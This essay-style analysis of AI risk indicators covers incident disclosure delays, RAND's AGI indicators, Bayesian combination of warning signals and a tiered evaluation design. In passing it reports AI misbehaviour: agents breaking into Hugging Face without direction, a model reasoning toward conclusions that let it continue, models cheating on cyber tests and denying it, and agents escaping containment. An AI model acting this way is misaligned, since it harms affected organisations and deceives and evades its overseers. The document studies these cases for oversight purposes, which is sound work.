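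The incident deadlines shorten the time between discovery and disclosure, which was already fairly short in the cases with known dates. Anthropic published its first three incidents six days after finding them. A 72-hour deadline would have cut three days from the three to four months between the earliest incident and its publication. For the fourth incident, even same-day disclosure would have cut less than six weeks from a delay of more than seven months. None of the deadlines starts until the company knows about the incident, so a company that seldom looks for incidents may have few to report. A duty to monitor internal models continuously would probably have shortened these delays much more.

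California's deadline also probably did not apply to most of these incidents. Its definition of a reportable incident covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. No one was hurt in the incidents in the table. OpenAI's discovery in May, which would have been the most valuable to report, looked even less serious at the time.

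### The costs of telling people sooner

Publishing quickly can make a disclosure less accurate. Anthropic first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, based on Claude's stated belief that its targets were simulated. It withdrew that judgement six weeks later. Further experiments showed that Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned with a bias towards conclusions that let it continue. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed, and attributes the mistake partly to its wish to publish quickly.

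Publishing early was still the better choice. The correction did little harm, and if Anthropic had waited for the full analysis, the public would have learned of the incidents 47 days after discovery instead of 6. Early disclosure also helps other companies find similar problems. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to begin its own review two days later, and Anthropic found three incidents the next day. If OpenAI had announced in early June that its agents were reaching the internet, Anthropic might have found its January and April incidents well before late July.

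Security can justify withholding the technical details of an incident, at least for a time, because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers find it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) left out the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, partly because publishing them would have exposed weaknesses in those organisations' systems. Such concerns seldom justify a delay in disclosing that an incident has happened.

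Disclosing information about capabilities does more commercial harm. Charnock and colleagues note that information about computing use or model families could reveal a company's research strategy, or a new training run long before the model's release. News that one company has shifted computing power to internal research could also push its competitors to do the same, which would harm safety as well as business. Details of safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model evade them.

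They think companies can avoid most of these drawbacks by giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public would get general summaries, while auditors and regulators would see sensitive figures under confidentiality agreements. A company could tell auditors immediately how its internal models relate to its public ones, and everyone else after a short delay. Outside access can also help the company. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses, which the company could then repair.

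Confidential access also involves delay, however: 83 days passed between Anthropic's August report and METR's review. Companies could much more quickly share whether a stronger model exists, whether staff are using it, and how it scores on a few standard tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores for internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If companies published the scores immediately, outsiders would see at least 57 percent of the current level at today's doubling time, compared with 31 percent after a six-month delay. Competitors would learn roughly how far ahead the company is, but not how it got there. The tests would need to be replaced often, because the most capable models already score near the maximum on some that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

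## RAND's indicators tied to disputed questions

Faster disclosure would give outsiders more recent figures, but they can still draw opposite conclusions from the same figure. In an early 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues set out what experts on artificial general intelligence (AGI) disagree about, then chose indicators that bear on each disagreement. They defined AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

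### The positions and what divides them

| Position | View of current methods | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | More computing power and small improvements are enough | AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | Deep learning also needs some specific new ideas | AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning has fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later |
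| Economic sceptic | Technical progress may be fast | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

RAND names Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as its example of a scaling maximalist. Its paradigm shift advocates include the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that language models lack a model of the world and cannot plan, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who is even more sceptical. The economic sceptics disagree with the others about how quickly the economy will adapt to AGI, which is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. A person can expect AGI by 2030 and still expect offices, factories and regulators to take decades to adapt to it.

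These positions come from disagreements over three cruxes: whether scaling up current methods will lead to AGI (the capability crux), how fast AGI would change the economy (the diffusion crux), and how fast AI would improve after reaching human level (the takeoff crux). On the takeoff crux, some experts expect gradual improvement that everyone can observe, and others expect a burst of progress inside laboratories. Still others think shortages of hardware, data or ideas would hold progress back for a decade or more.

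Sarma and colleagues also ask what evidence would settle each crux. For capability, the evidence would be whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle problems unlike anything in their training data. For takeoff, it would be the share of AI research that AI does, although that share may have to rise just to keep progress at its current pace. They doubt that current data can settle the diffusion crux, because both sides would expect rapid adoption with no visible effect on the economy at this stage.

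### The five indicator domains

| Domain | What to monitor | Disputed question | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that resist memorisation | Are current methods sufficient? | Expert level on some tests, well below it on newer ones such as FrontierMath |
| Research automation | Share of AI research tasks automated; AI's part in new research directions | Takeoff | Large reported productivity gains, but people direct strategy and form new hypotheses |
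| Economic utility | Productivity, depth of adoption, national statistics | Diffusion | Gains for some workers, none visible in national statistics |
| Compute investment | Cost of training runs, and whether ability keeps rising with it | Does scaling have diminishing returns? | Largest runs cost $100 million to $1 billion |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | None; it informs security policy | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone |

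The domains and cruxes don't match one to one. Fluid intelligence and compute investment both bear on the capability crux, and sensitive capabilities bear on none of the three cruxes. A security agency has good reason to track whether models can carry out cyberattacks, but the answer won't show whether the economy will change quickly.

### What the robustness ratings measure

Sarma and colleagues separately rate six signals that people use to judge when AGI will arrive. They give a "high" rating to growth in training compute, capital investment and the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. The continuation of scaling laws gets "medium", while specific AGI dates and forecasts of economic impact get "low". The ratings assess how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date.

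Some of RAND's high ratings look generous. The companies that invest most in AI also make the boldest predictions about it, so, as RAND acknowledges, their spending does not independently confirm their forecasts. The median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. That is a large shift, but forecasters have tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, and 2047, then 24 years away, fits that pattern.

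The ratings also don't cover how well an indicator distinguishes between competing views. Growth in training compute has a high rating even though, as noted earlier, it does little to separate people who think scaling will keep working from people who doubt it.

### Why a high score can leave two views tied

With several hypotheses, Bayes' rule multiplies each one's prior probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then divides by the sum of these products. The hypotheses must not overlap, so this example uses a simplified version of RAND's positions. Its likelihoods for a very high mathematics score are invented.

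| View | Prior | Chance of a high score under this view | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough, and the economy changes fast | 1/3 | 0.7 | 47% |
| Scaling is not enough | 1/3 | 0.1 | 7% |
| Scaling is enough, but the economy changes slowly | 1/3 | 0.7 | 47% |

The first posterior is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.7), or about 47 percent. The score is strong evidence against the second view, with a likelihood ratio of 7, but it can't separate the first view from the third because it was equally likely under both. A harder mathematics test would have the same problem.

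The posteriors depend only on the ratios between the likelihoods, not on how surprising the score was overall. If the three likelihoods had been 0.07, 0.01 and 0.07, the score would have astonished almost everyone, but the posteriors would have been the same.

Distinguishing the first view from the third requires an observation about the economy. Suppose a large rise in national productivity within three years has a 50 percent chance under the first view and a 5 percent chance under the other two. If it happened, the probability of the first view would rise from 47 to 90 percent, and that of the third would fall to 9 percent. The timing also matters. If all three views gave a 95 percent chance of no visible effect by the end of 2026, the absence of an effect now would not change their probabilities.

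### How the status entries aged

The entry on fluid intelligence went out of date fastest. The best FrontierMath score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The entry also placed models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, although another chapter of the RAND report put Gemini 3 Deep Think at roughly 85 percent in February.

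AI then began to solve problems whose answers nobody knew. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) reports that language models became able to do mathematical research during the year and can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

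The entry on sensitive capabilities is outdated at least for cybersecurity, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without anyone directing them to. The entry on research automation is less outdated. AI does far more of the work than it did, but people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies in AI-assisted mathematics and science, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

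On compute, Todd finds that larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of use and better scaffolds have all kept producing gains. That favours the view that scaling still works, but it doesn't show that it will be enough for AGI.

The economic entry is still broadly accurate. Todd sees no large effect on GDP or employment, even though the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion by July. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Economic sceptics predicted fast technical progress with little change in the wider economy. Most scaling maximalists probably didn't expect large economic effects by 2026 either, so this is only weak evidence for the sceptics.

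### Who saw it coming, and who changed their minds

Scaling maximalists came closest to predicting the pace of AI progress. Todd finds that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic and nearly everyone else was too pessimistic. Events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, the scenario that Sarma and colleagues treat as the most detailed statement of the maximalist position. By contrast, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics.

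Todd was more bullish than most, but forecast a FrontierMath score of only 32 percent by the end of 2026. He gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem of that importance by December 2027. He has since said these forecasts were much too slow, partly because he gave too little weight to the faster trend that began in 2024.

The best-known advocates of a paradigm shift have not changed their position. *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, sees the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence is arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is an odd sort of superintelligence. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published three weeks before the proof, arguing that a small model with good data forms a better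 picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but compares it to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess. He points out that Alpöge guided the work for months and that it relied on Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, resources with few equivalents in other fields.

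There is a good argument for this reply. *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) argues that mathematics suits current AI unusually well because computers can check proofs, the work needs no physical experiments, and much of the literature is available digitally. It describes AI's ability as extremely uneven, and much weaker on tasks that are subjective or depend on the real world. If paradigm shift advocates expected limits mainly on such tasks, a high mathematics score was never very unlikely on their view. Raising its likelihood from 0.1 to 0.5 in the example changes the posteriors to 37, 26 and 37 percent, so the score loses most of its power to distinguish between the views.

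But this defence works only if they held that view beforehand, and Marcus's record is mixed. He did predict in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, which helps explain why mathematics came first. But he also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that Todd counts as one of the few to anticipate this year's progress in mathematics. This suggests that Marcus thought success this soon was very unlikely, so his confidence should have fallen at least somewhat.

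*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who draws the opposite lesson from the same fact. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that people can reliably test, including making AI better at building AI. If Marcus is right, gains in AI research should lag well behind gains in mathematics, and if Yudkowsky is right, they should soon follow. Research automation is therefore a better indicator for this dispute than another mathematics test.

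### Triggering a review or a response

Sarma and colleagues advise against treating their indicators as automatic tripwires. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that experts dispute what crossing one means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

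The Riemann proof illustrates the first two problems. If a government had promised to halt large training runs once AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, officials would now be arguing about whether a proof counts when a mathematician guided the AI for months. Some experts would be telling them that the danger is close, and others that little has changed.

The same RAND report calls for "clear reassessment triggers". Two examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. Either would require planners to revise any assumption that AGI is far off. This is consistent with the advice against tripwires, because these triggers commit people only to reconsider their plans by a certain time, not to take a particular action.

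As with canaries, a cheaper response can have a lower threshold. A signal that is correct 31 percent of the time gives about 2.2 false alarms for every correct warning. Those false alarms waste about $450,000 if each leads to a $200,000 review, and about $670 million if each leads to a release delay that costs $300 million.

Review triggers still need clear definitions. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26 percent of its research and development and at least collaborates on over 90 percent. Anthropic has therefore passed the 50 percent trigger if "substantially automated" includes collaboration, but is only about halfway there if Claude must lead the work.

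Supporters of tripwires, who value them for committing people before the pressure arrives, would probably reply that RAND's history supports their view. Governments had not promised to do anything when AI passed a bar exam, so their inaction doesn't show that such promises fail, and may show what happens without them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a similar pattern among individuals. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago many sceptics, including himself, would have named two signs that it was time to panic: AI agents escaping containment and AI solving the most famous problems in mathematics. Both have now happened. He changed his mind, but complains that others name a new sign each time. A review panel could also keep naming new signs.

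Reviews also use up lead time. The earlier example left three months of slack after testing, reporting and acting, so an extra four-month review would make the response a month late. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, there may be too little time to gather evidence and then adjust. This weakens their case against tripwires in the scenario where a late response would do the most harm.

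One compromise is to start a 30-day review when the threshold is crossed. At the end, a precaution chosen in advance, such as restricting access to the model, would take effect unless the reviewers published their reasons for waiving it. Reviewers could still account for unforeseen circumstances, but they would have to justify inaction publicly. The precaution would have to cause fairly little disruption and be easy to reverse, because some alarms will be false.

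## Combining indicators into a portfolio

A review panel needs more than one indicator, because none of the published ones does well on all six criteria. The table compares nine of them. The ratings are judgements based on how each indicator works and what has happened when people used it.

| Indicator | Lead time | Specificity | Cheap and repeatable | Robust to noise | Independent of developers | Discriminates between hypotheses |
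|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High: known before training starts | Low: measures size, not ability | High: a simple calculation | High: cannot saturate | Medium: chip suppliers can confirm some of it | Low: growth fits rival views |
| Canaries | Unproven: variable binding gave almost no notice | Low: each leads to many outcomes | Low: needs experts and sometimes a model's internals | Low: vague definitions | Medium: outsiders draw the map | Medium: helped with one dispute about scaling |
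| Precursory capabilities | High for early skills, lower for later ones | Low for early skills, higher for later ones | Medium: many separate tests | Low: models can bypass a skill with shortcuts | Low: developers test and report | Low: the same skills fit rival views |
| Alert thresholds | Medium: about one testing interval | Medium: can go off long before the danger | Medium: full rounds every few months | Medium: small tests, changing definitions | Low: the company sets, runs and judges them | Low: a crossing fits most views |
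| METR's time horizon | High: projects dates months ahead | Low: software skill has many uses | Medium: quick to run, but long tasks are costly to make | Medium: steady growth rate, noisy top readings | High: METR runs the tests | Medium: shows a speed-up but not its cause |
| Uplift trials | Low: results arrive after release | High: people attempt the work itself | Low: $1.9 million for one laboratory trial | Medium: random assignment, but few successes | Medium: outsiders run them but need unfiltered models | High: show whether test scores carry over to practice |
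| IST's warning levels | Low: incidents have to happen first | Medium: real events, some broad indicators | Medium: cheap, but analysts may disagree | Low: the same incidents can fit four levels | Medium: IST rates what others disclose | Low: bad tests and bad models look alike |
| GovAI's fourteen metrics | Mixed: test scores lead, defects lag | Medium: aimed at one outcome | Mixed: some figures exist, others need new systems | Medium: prices and priorities also affect them | Low: most of the data are internal | Medium: separate automation from weaker oversight |
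| RAND's indicators | Mixed: investment leads, productivity lags | Low: aimed at AGI in general | Medium: mostly existing figures | Low: some tests saturated within months | Medium: public and company figures | High: four of the five domains bear on a dispute |

Training compute and the first precursor skills are the earliest indicators, but they are also the least specific. Laboratory trials are the most valid measure and the slowest.

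The nine indicators differ in who measures them and whether anyone has to act on the results. Definite duties mostly depend on figures that AI developers supply. The EU and three US states attach legal obligations to a compute total that the developer calculates, and company frameworks attach response plans to the company's own tests. METR's time horizon and the Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels come from outsiders, but no one has promised to act when they rise. The people who developed the warning levels told the institute that the levels should help policymakers see when to pause and intervene, which leaves the decision with policymakers.

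A dispute over one of Anthropic's safety thresholds shows why this matters. Under the July 2026 version of the company's safety policy, Anthropic reaches its threshold on AI-driven acceleration if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than extra compute or other inputs. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's audit that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the audit. METR's central estimate was almost exactly twofold, so both readings are defensible, but the policy's wording leaves the decision to Anthropic.

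### Coverage and redundancy

A portfolio has good coverage if it includes measures for every outcome of concern and every route to it. It has redundancy if several measures cover each route and fail for different reasons. For example, three biology exams give little redundancy if none of them tests manual skill, while an exam combined with a laboratory trial gives much more.

Loss of control is a good test of a portfolio's coverage because it could happen in very different ways. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe routes ranging from an AI system rapidly copying itself off its developer's computers to people gradually losing power. A monitor for unauthorised copying would miss people's gradual loss of power.

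Suppose that 70 percent of cases follow a sudden route and 30 percent a gradual one. Three independent indicators each have a 60 percent hit rate, but only on the route they watch. If all three watch the sudden route, at least one signals in 94 percent of sudden cases and in none of the gradual ones, so the overall hit rate is 66 percent. Moving one indicator to the gradual route gives

0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 60% = 77%

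With these figures, the move is worthwhile if the gradual route accounts for more than about 14 percent of cases. A first indicator on a neglected route adds more than a third indicator on a well-watched one, unless the neglected route is very unlikely.

| Outcome or route | What watches it now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Alert thresholds, automated tests, uplift trials | Trials of current models, and of people with some training |
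| Cyberattacks | Alert thresholds, time horizon, incident reports | Tests against well-defended targets |
| Automation of AI research | GovAI's metrics, time horizon, RAND's indicators | Data that developers do not control |
| Sudden loss of control | Precursory capabilities, IST's warning levels | Tests that models cannot recognise as tests |
| Gradual loss of control | GovAI's oversight metrics, inside AI companies | Reliance on AI in governments, other companies and infrastructure |

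Most of the nine indicators share a gap because they test finished models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, so a test scheduled for just before release would not have covered it.

None of the nine indicators tracks how soon a dangerous ability reaches open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. In July 2026 AISI found that the best of these models trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This gap limits how long safeguards on closed models can protect anyone. If a response takes nine months after an ability appears in a closed model, as in the earlier examples, it would finish two to five months after an open model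 gained the same ability.

The nine also provide little information about whether society could withstand an attack. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose indicators of a country's vulnerability (such as its reliance on digital services), its capacity to cope with a shock (such as stockpiles of medical supplies) and its capacity for long-term adaptation (such as screening orders for synthetic DNA). In a trial on Australia, they found useful public data on health emergencies but no comparable index for cybersecurity. They also struggled to judge whether Australia's results were good enough, because nobody has defined adequate resilience to AI. The framework is only a prototype, but indicators like these would help show whether a dangerous model could do serious harm in a given country.

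### Rules for combining signals

Suppose three independent indicators watch the same outcome, each with a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. If officials sound the alarm when any one of them signals, they miss the outcome only when all three are silent:

hit rate = 1 − 0.4³ = 94%

false-alarm rate = 1 − 0.9³ = 27%

If they require at least two signals, the rates are

hit rate = 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 65%

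false-alarm rate = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 3%

| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after an alarm (prior 10%) | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator on its own | 60% | 10% | 40% | 4.7% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 27% | 28% | 1.0% |
| At least two of three | 65% | 3% | 72% | 3.9% |
| All three | 22% | 0.1% | 96% | 8.0% |

Requiring two of three indicators to signal catches slightly more real cases than relying on a single indicator and raises less than a third as many false alarms. Requiring only one of the three catches the most real cases, but an alarm under that rule is weaker evidence than a signal from a single indicator watched alone. As with single indicators, the looser rule suits responses that need few resources, and the stricter rule suits responses that need many.

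Officials can use both rules at once, because the number of signals contains more information than either rule uses. By Bayes' rule, each signal multiplies the odds of the outcome by 6 (0.6 / 0.1), and each silence multiplies them by 0.44 (0.4 / 0.9). One signal and two silences multiply the odds by only 1.2, which raises the probability from 10 to 12 percent. Two signals and one silence raise it to 64 percent. A lone signal is weak evidence because, if the outcome were coming, at least one of the other two indicators would probably have signalled too.

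Multiplying likelihood ratios also lets analysts give more weight to better indicators. But they would have to estimate the ratios, and a simple count may work almost as well. Sarma and colleagues consider combining several imperfect signals more important than finding one definitive metric.

### When indicators fail together

The 94 percent figure depends on the indicators being independent. Suppose instead that a shared failure silences all three a fifth of the time, and that each still has a 60 percent hit rate overall. Each must then have a hit rate of 75 percent when the shared failure is absent, because 0.8 × 75 is 60. The chance that at least one signals is

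0.8 × (1 − 0.25³) = 79%

The chance of missing the outcome has risen from 6 to 21 percent, although each indicator performs as well as before when tested separately. When none of the three signals, the probability of the outcome is now 3 percent instead of 1 percent. The two-of-three rule performs almost the same as before, and its hit rate rises slightly, to 68 percent, because indicators that fail together also tend to signal together.

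Adding more indicators of the same kind would not help much. A fourth indicator that shares the same failure raises the chance of at least one hit only from 79 to 80 percent, and adding more cannot raise it above 80 percent. A fourth indicator with the same 60 percent hit rate that is independent of the other three raises the chance to 91 or 92 percent.

Shared test sets are a likely reason for several indicators to fail at once. Chan and colleagues point out that trials comparing people with AI on research tasks have many of the same weaknesses as the automated tests they use, including that they don't closely resemble real work. They also report that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber tests. Any threshold, trend or safety report that relied on those tests would have stopped showing progress at the same time.

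Cheating can distort many tests at once, usually by raising scores. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models in an AISI study cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. An evaluator who checked a score by asking the model whether it had cheated would therefore often get a false answer that agreed with a wrong score.

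Several reports can also depend on one developer's data. Anthropic's risk report, METR's audit and Cotra's post all discuss the pace of Anthropic's research, and all three rely largely on Anthropic's internal evidence. If Anthropic's records were wrong, all three could be wrong in the same direction. Cotra saw only the public version of the audit. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it.

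An evaluator can also stop testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests in response to its own incident and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. The pause was the right decision, but it would have left any government that relied on AISI alone for those tests without new results.

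People who interpret the evidence can make the same errors too. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI laboratories have overlapping social networks and incentives. Agreement between two groups of experts is weaker evidence if they read the same posts and talk to the same people.

Portfolio designers can look for shared failures by asking, for each pair of indicators, what single event would make both uninformative. A shortage of long tasks would make both METR's time horizon and AISI's cyber time horizon uninformative. The two organisations use different tasks, but AISI borrowed its method from METR, and both suites have few tasks that the best models fail.

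### The Frontier AI Trends Report as a working portfolio

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), comes closest to a public portfolio run by a government. It combines two years of tests on more than 30 leading systems. The third column of the table adds later AISI work, published as separate posts and papers.

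| Domain | Headline trend in December 2025 | Later evidence from AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Length of tasks that models complete doubled about every 8 months | Every 4.7 months by February 2026, then faster |
| Chemistry and biology | Scores up to 60% above those of experts with doctorates on open-ended questions | Studies of specialised biology models in October 2026 |
| Autonomy | Success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40% in under two years | Measured ability depends on how much compute testers allow |
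| Loss of control | Success on simplified self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60%; no spontaneous attempts | Agents took unsanctioned actions in AISI's own tests |
| Safeguards | Expert time needed to find a general jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two models | An automated attack that works on the best-defended systems |
| Effects on society | A third of people surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional support or company | A test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI |
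| Open models | 4 to 8 months behind closed models | 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks |

The report's best feature is that it measures the same domain in several ways. In biology, AISI combined short questions, long protocol-writing tasks, troubleshooting and a study of novices, then checked selected protocols in a real laboratory. These measures can disagree, which is useful. Models could already retrieve the genetic sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but struggled to assemble a complete design.

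Measuring safeguards separately was also a good decision. UK AISI found that capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in models' resistance to attack, so a portfolio that tracked capability alone would tell readers very little about how easily criminals could misuse a model. AISI found a general jailbreak for every system it tested, including the one that took seven hours to break.

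AISI's report has gaps as a warning system. It doesn't name the models or companies behind its results, so readers can't tell which product a bad result concerns. It sets no thresholds, specifies no response to any trend and warns against reading it as a forecast. It doesn't cover wider economic effects or how much research AI does inside laboratories. AISI also withholds its methods for the most dangerous tests, which is sensible but prevents others from checking them. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them and doesn't give them as much compute as they could use.

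AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but its list of publications in late November 2026 included no second one. The separate updates come out faster, and some cover new topics. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This is a concern for other indicators too, because incident counts are less complete when monitors catch less. But with separate updates, readers have to assemble the overall picture from many posts and can easily overlook a domain that has had no update.

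An annual edition can miss large changes in the cyber trend. An official who planned with December's 8-month doubling time would have expected the length of tasks that models can complete to grow 2.8-fold in a year. AISI's estimate two months later was 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either trend predicted. The faster pace does not depend on one unusual model, since leaving out any single earlier model keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

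By then the test was close to its limit. The longest task took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI could still calculate a time horizon only because it capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, a small budget for such tasks, and success rates without the cap were too high.

AISI's harder tests, two simulated attacks on small company networks, could still measure improvement. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The networks had no active defences, and the models started with access to them, so the results don't show how a model would do against a well-protected company.

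### A tiered design

AISI's experience suggests a design in which measures that need few resources run all the time, their signals prompt more resource-intensive tests, and trials with people check what the test results mean. The schedule below is a proposal. METR has suggested the two trials a year, but the other intervals are rough choices that should shorten if progress speeds up.

| Tier | Measures | Who runs it | How often | What happens after a signal |
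|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Continuous | Compute totals, automated tests, incident monitoring, figures on internal AI use | Developers, who send all results to a government institute | Every major internal version, and at least monthly | Any one signal starts tier 2 within two weeks |
| 2. Intensive | Long tasks, simulated attacks, red-teaming, audits of internal data | Government institutes and independent evaluators | After a signal, and every three months regardless | Two independent signals start precautions and put the model in the next trial |
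| 3. Human trials | Novices and trained people working with and without AI | Non-profits or government institutes that developers do not control | Twice a year | Results reset the thresholds in tiers 1 and 2 |

Only developers can test every internal version, so they run the first tier, which makes it the least independent. Outsiders can check parts of it. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders estimate headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources. The quarterly tests in the second tier should go ahead even when the first tier produces no warning, since otherwise a developer with broken or dishonest monitoring would never face a closer test.

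The saving can be large. Suppose 100 models a year go through the first tier and 10 are dangerous. With the three independent indicators from the earlier example and the any-one rule, about 9 dangerous and 24 harmless models move to the second tier. If that tier has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, about 8 dangerous and 2 or 3 harmless models remain. Testing 11 models in separate trials at $1.9 million each would cost about $21 million, compared with $190 million for all 100. Testing several models in one trial would cost even less.

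Each tier also misses some dangerous models. The first two catch 84 percent (0.94 × 0.9). If action had to wait for a trial with 80 percent power to confirm the danger, the share would fall to 67 percent, and the response would come months later. Precautions should therefore start after the second tier. A negative trial with enough power could justify relaxing them.

An indicator needs a retirement rule as well as a threshold. Evaluators should stop using one as a warning when its result can no longer change a decision, because leading models score near the maximum or because, like Google's repeated cyber alert, it goes off for every new model. Before switching, they should run the old and new tests side by side on several models so they don't mistake a difference between the tests for a change in AI. A retired test can still have a narrower use. AISI's cyber tasks are nearly useless for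 ranking the best closed models, but in July they still helped show how far behind the open models were.

Work on the replacement has to start long before the old test fails. Suppose a test's longest task takes 12 hours, models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, and a replacement takes 9 months to build. The work has to begin when the horizon is

12 / 2^(9/4.7) = 3.2 hours

At that point, scores on the test would still seem to have plenty of room to rise. The evaluation teams also need steady funding, because a sponsor who waits until the test is visibly saturated will fund its replacement nine months too late.

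### More indicators, more room to choose

A larger portfolio makes it easier to select evidence for either side of an argument. Suppose officials track 20 independent indicators, each with a 10 percent false-alarm rate and a 60 percent hit rate. If the outcome is not coming, the chance that at least one indicator signals anyway is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. If it is coming, at least one will almost certainly fail to signal. Either way, both those who want to raise the alarm and those who want to dismiss it can usually cite an accurate reading.

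In spring 2026, a person could have cited AISI's 8-month doubling time for cyber capability from the previous autumn, its 4.7-month estimate from February, or the new models that exceeded both trends. All three were genuine AISI findings, but they imply very different deadlines.

The objection is strong against a collection of indicators with no rule for combining them, such as the *Frontier AI Trends Report* and most published lists. It is much weaker if officials set the rule in advance. If they raise an alarm only when at least 5 of the 20 indicators signal, the false-alarm rate is about 4 percent and the hit rate is over 99 percent. Real indicators would do worse because they tend to fail together, but under a fixed rule, one indicator signaling or failing to signal wouldn't decide the matter on its own.

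Officials would also need to follow the same fixed list and reporting schedule as companies, and announce any additions or removals before seeing the next results. Otherwise, a government could drop an indicator just as it became inconvenient and present the change as routine maintenance. Someone would still have to choose which indicators to include and how to count those that overlap. Three tests built on the same questions should count as one, and the people who make these decisions should not work for the company whose release depends on the count.
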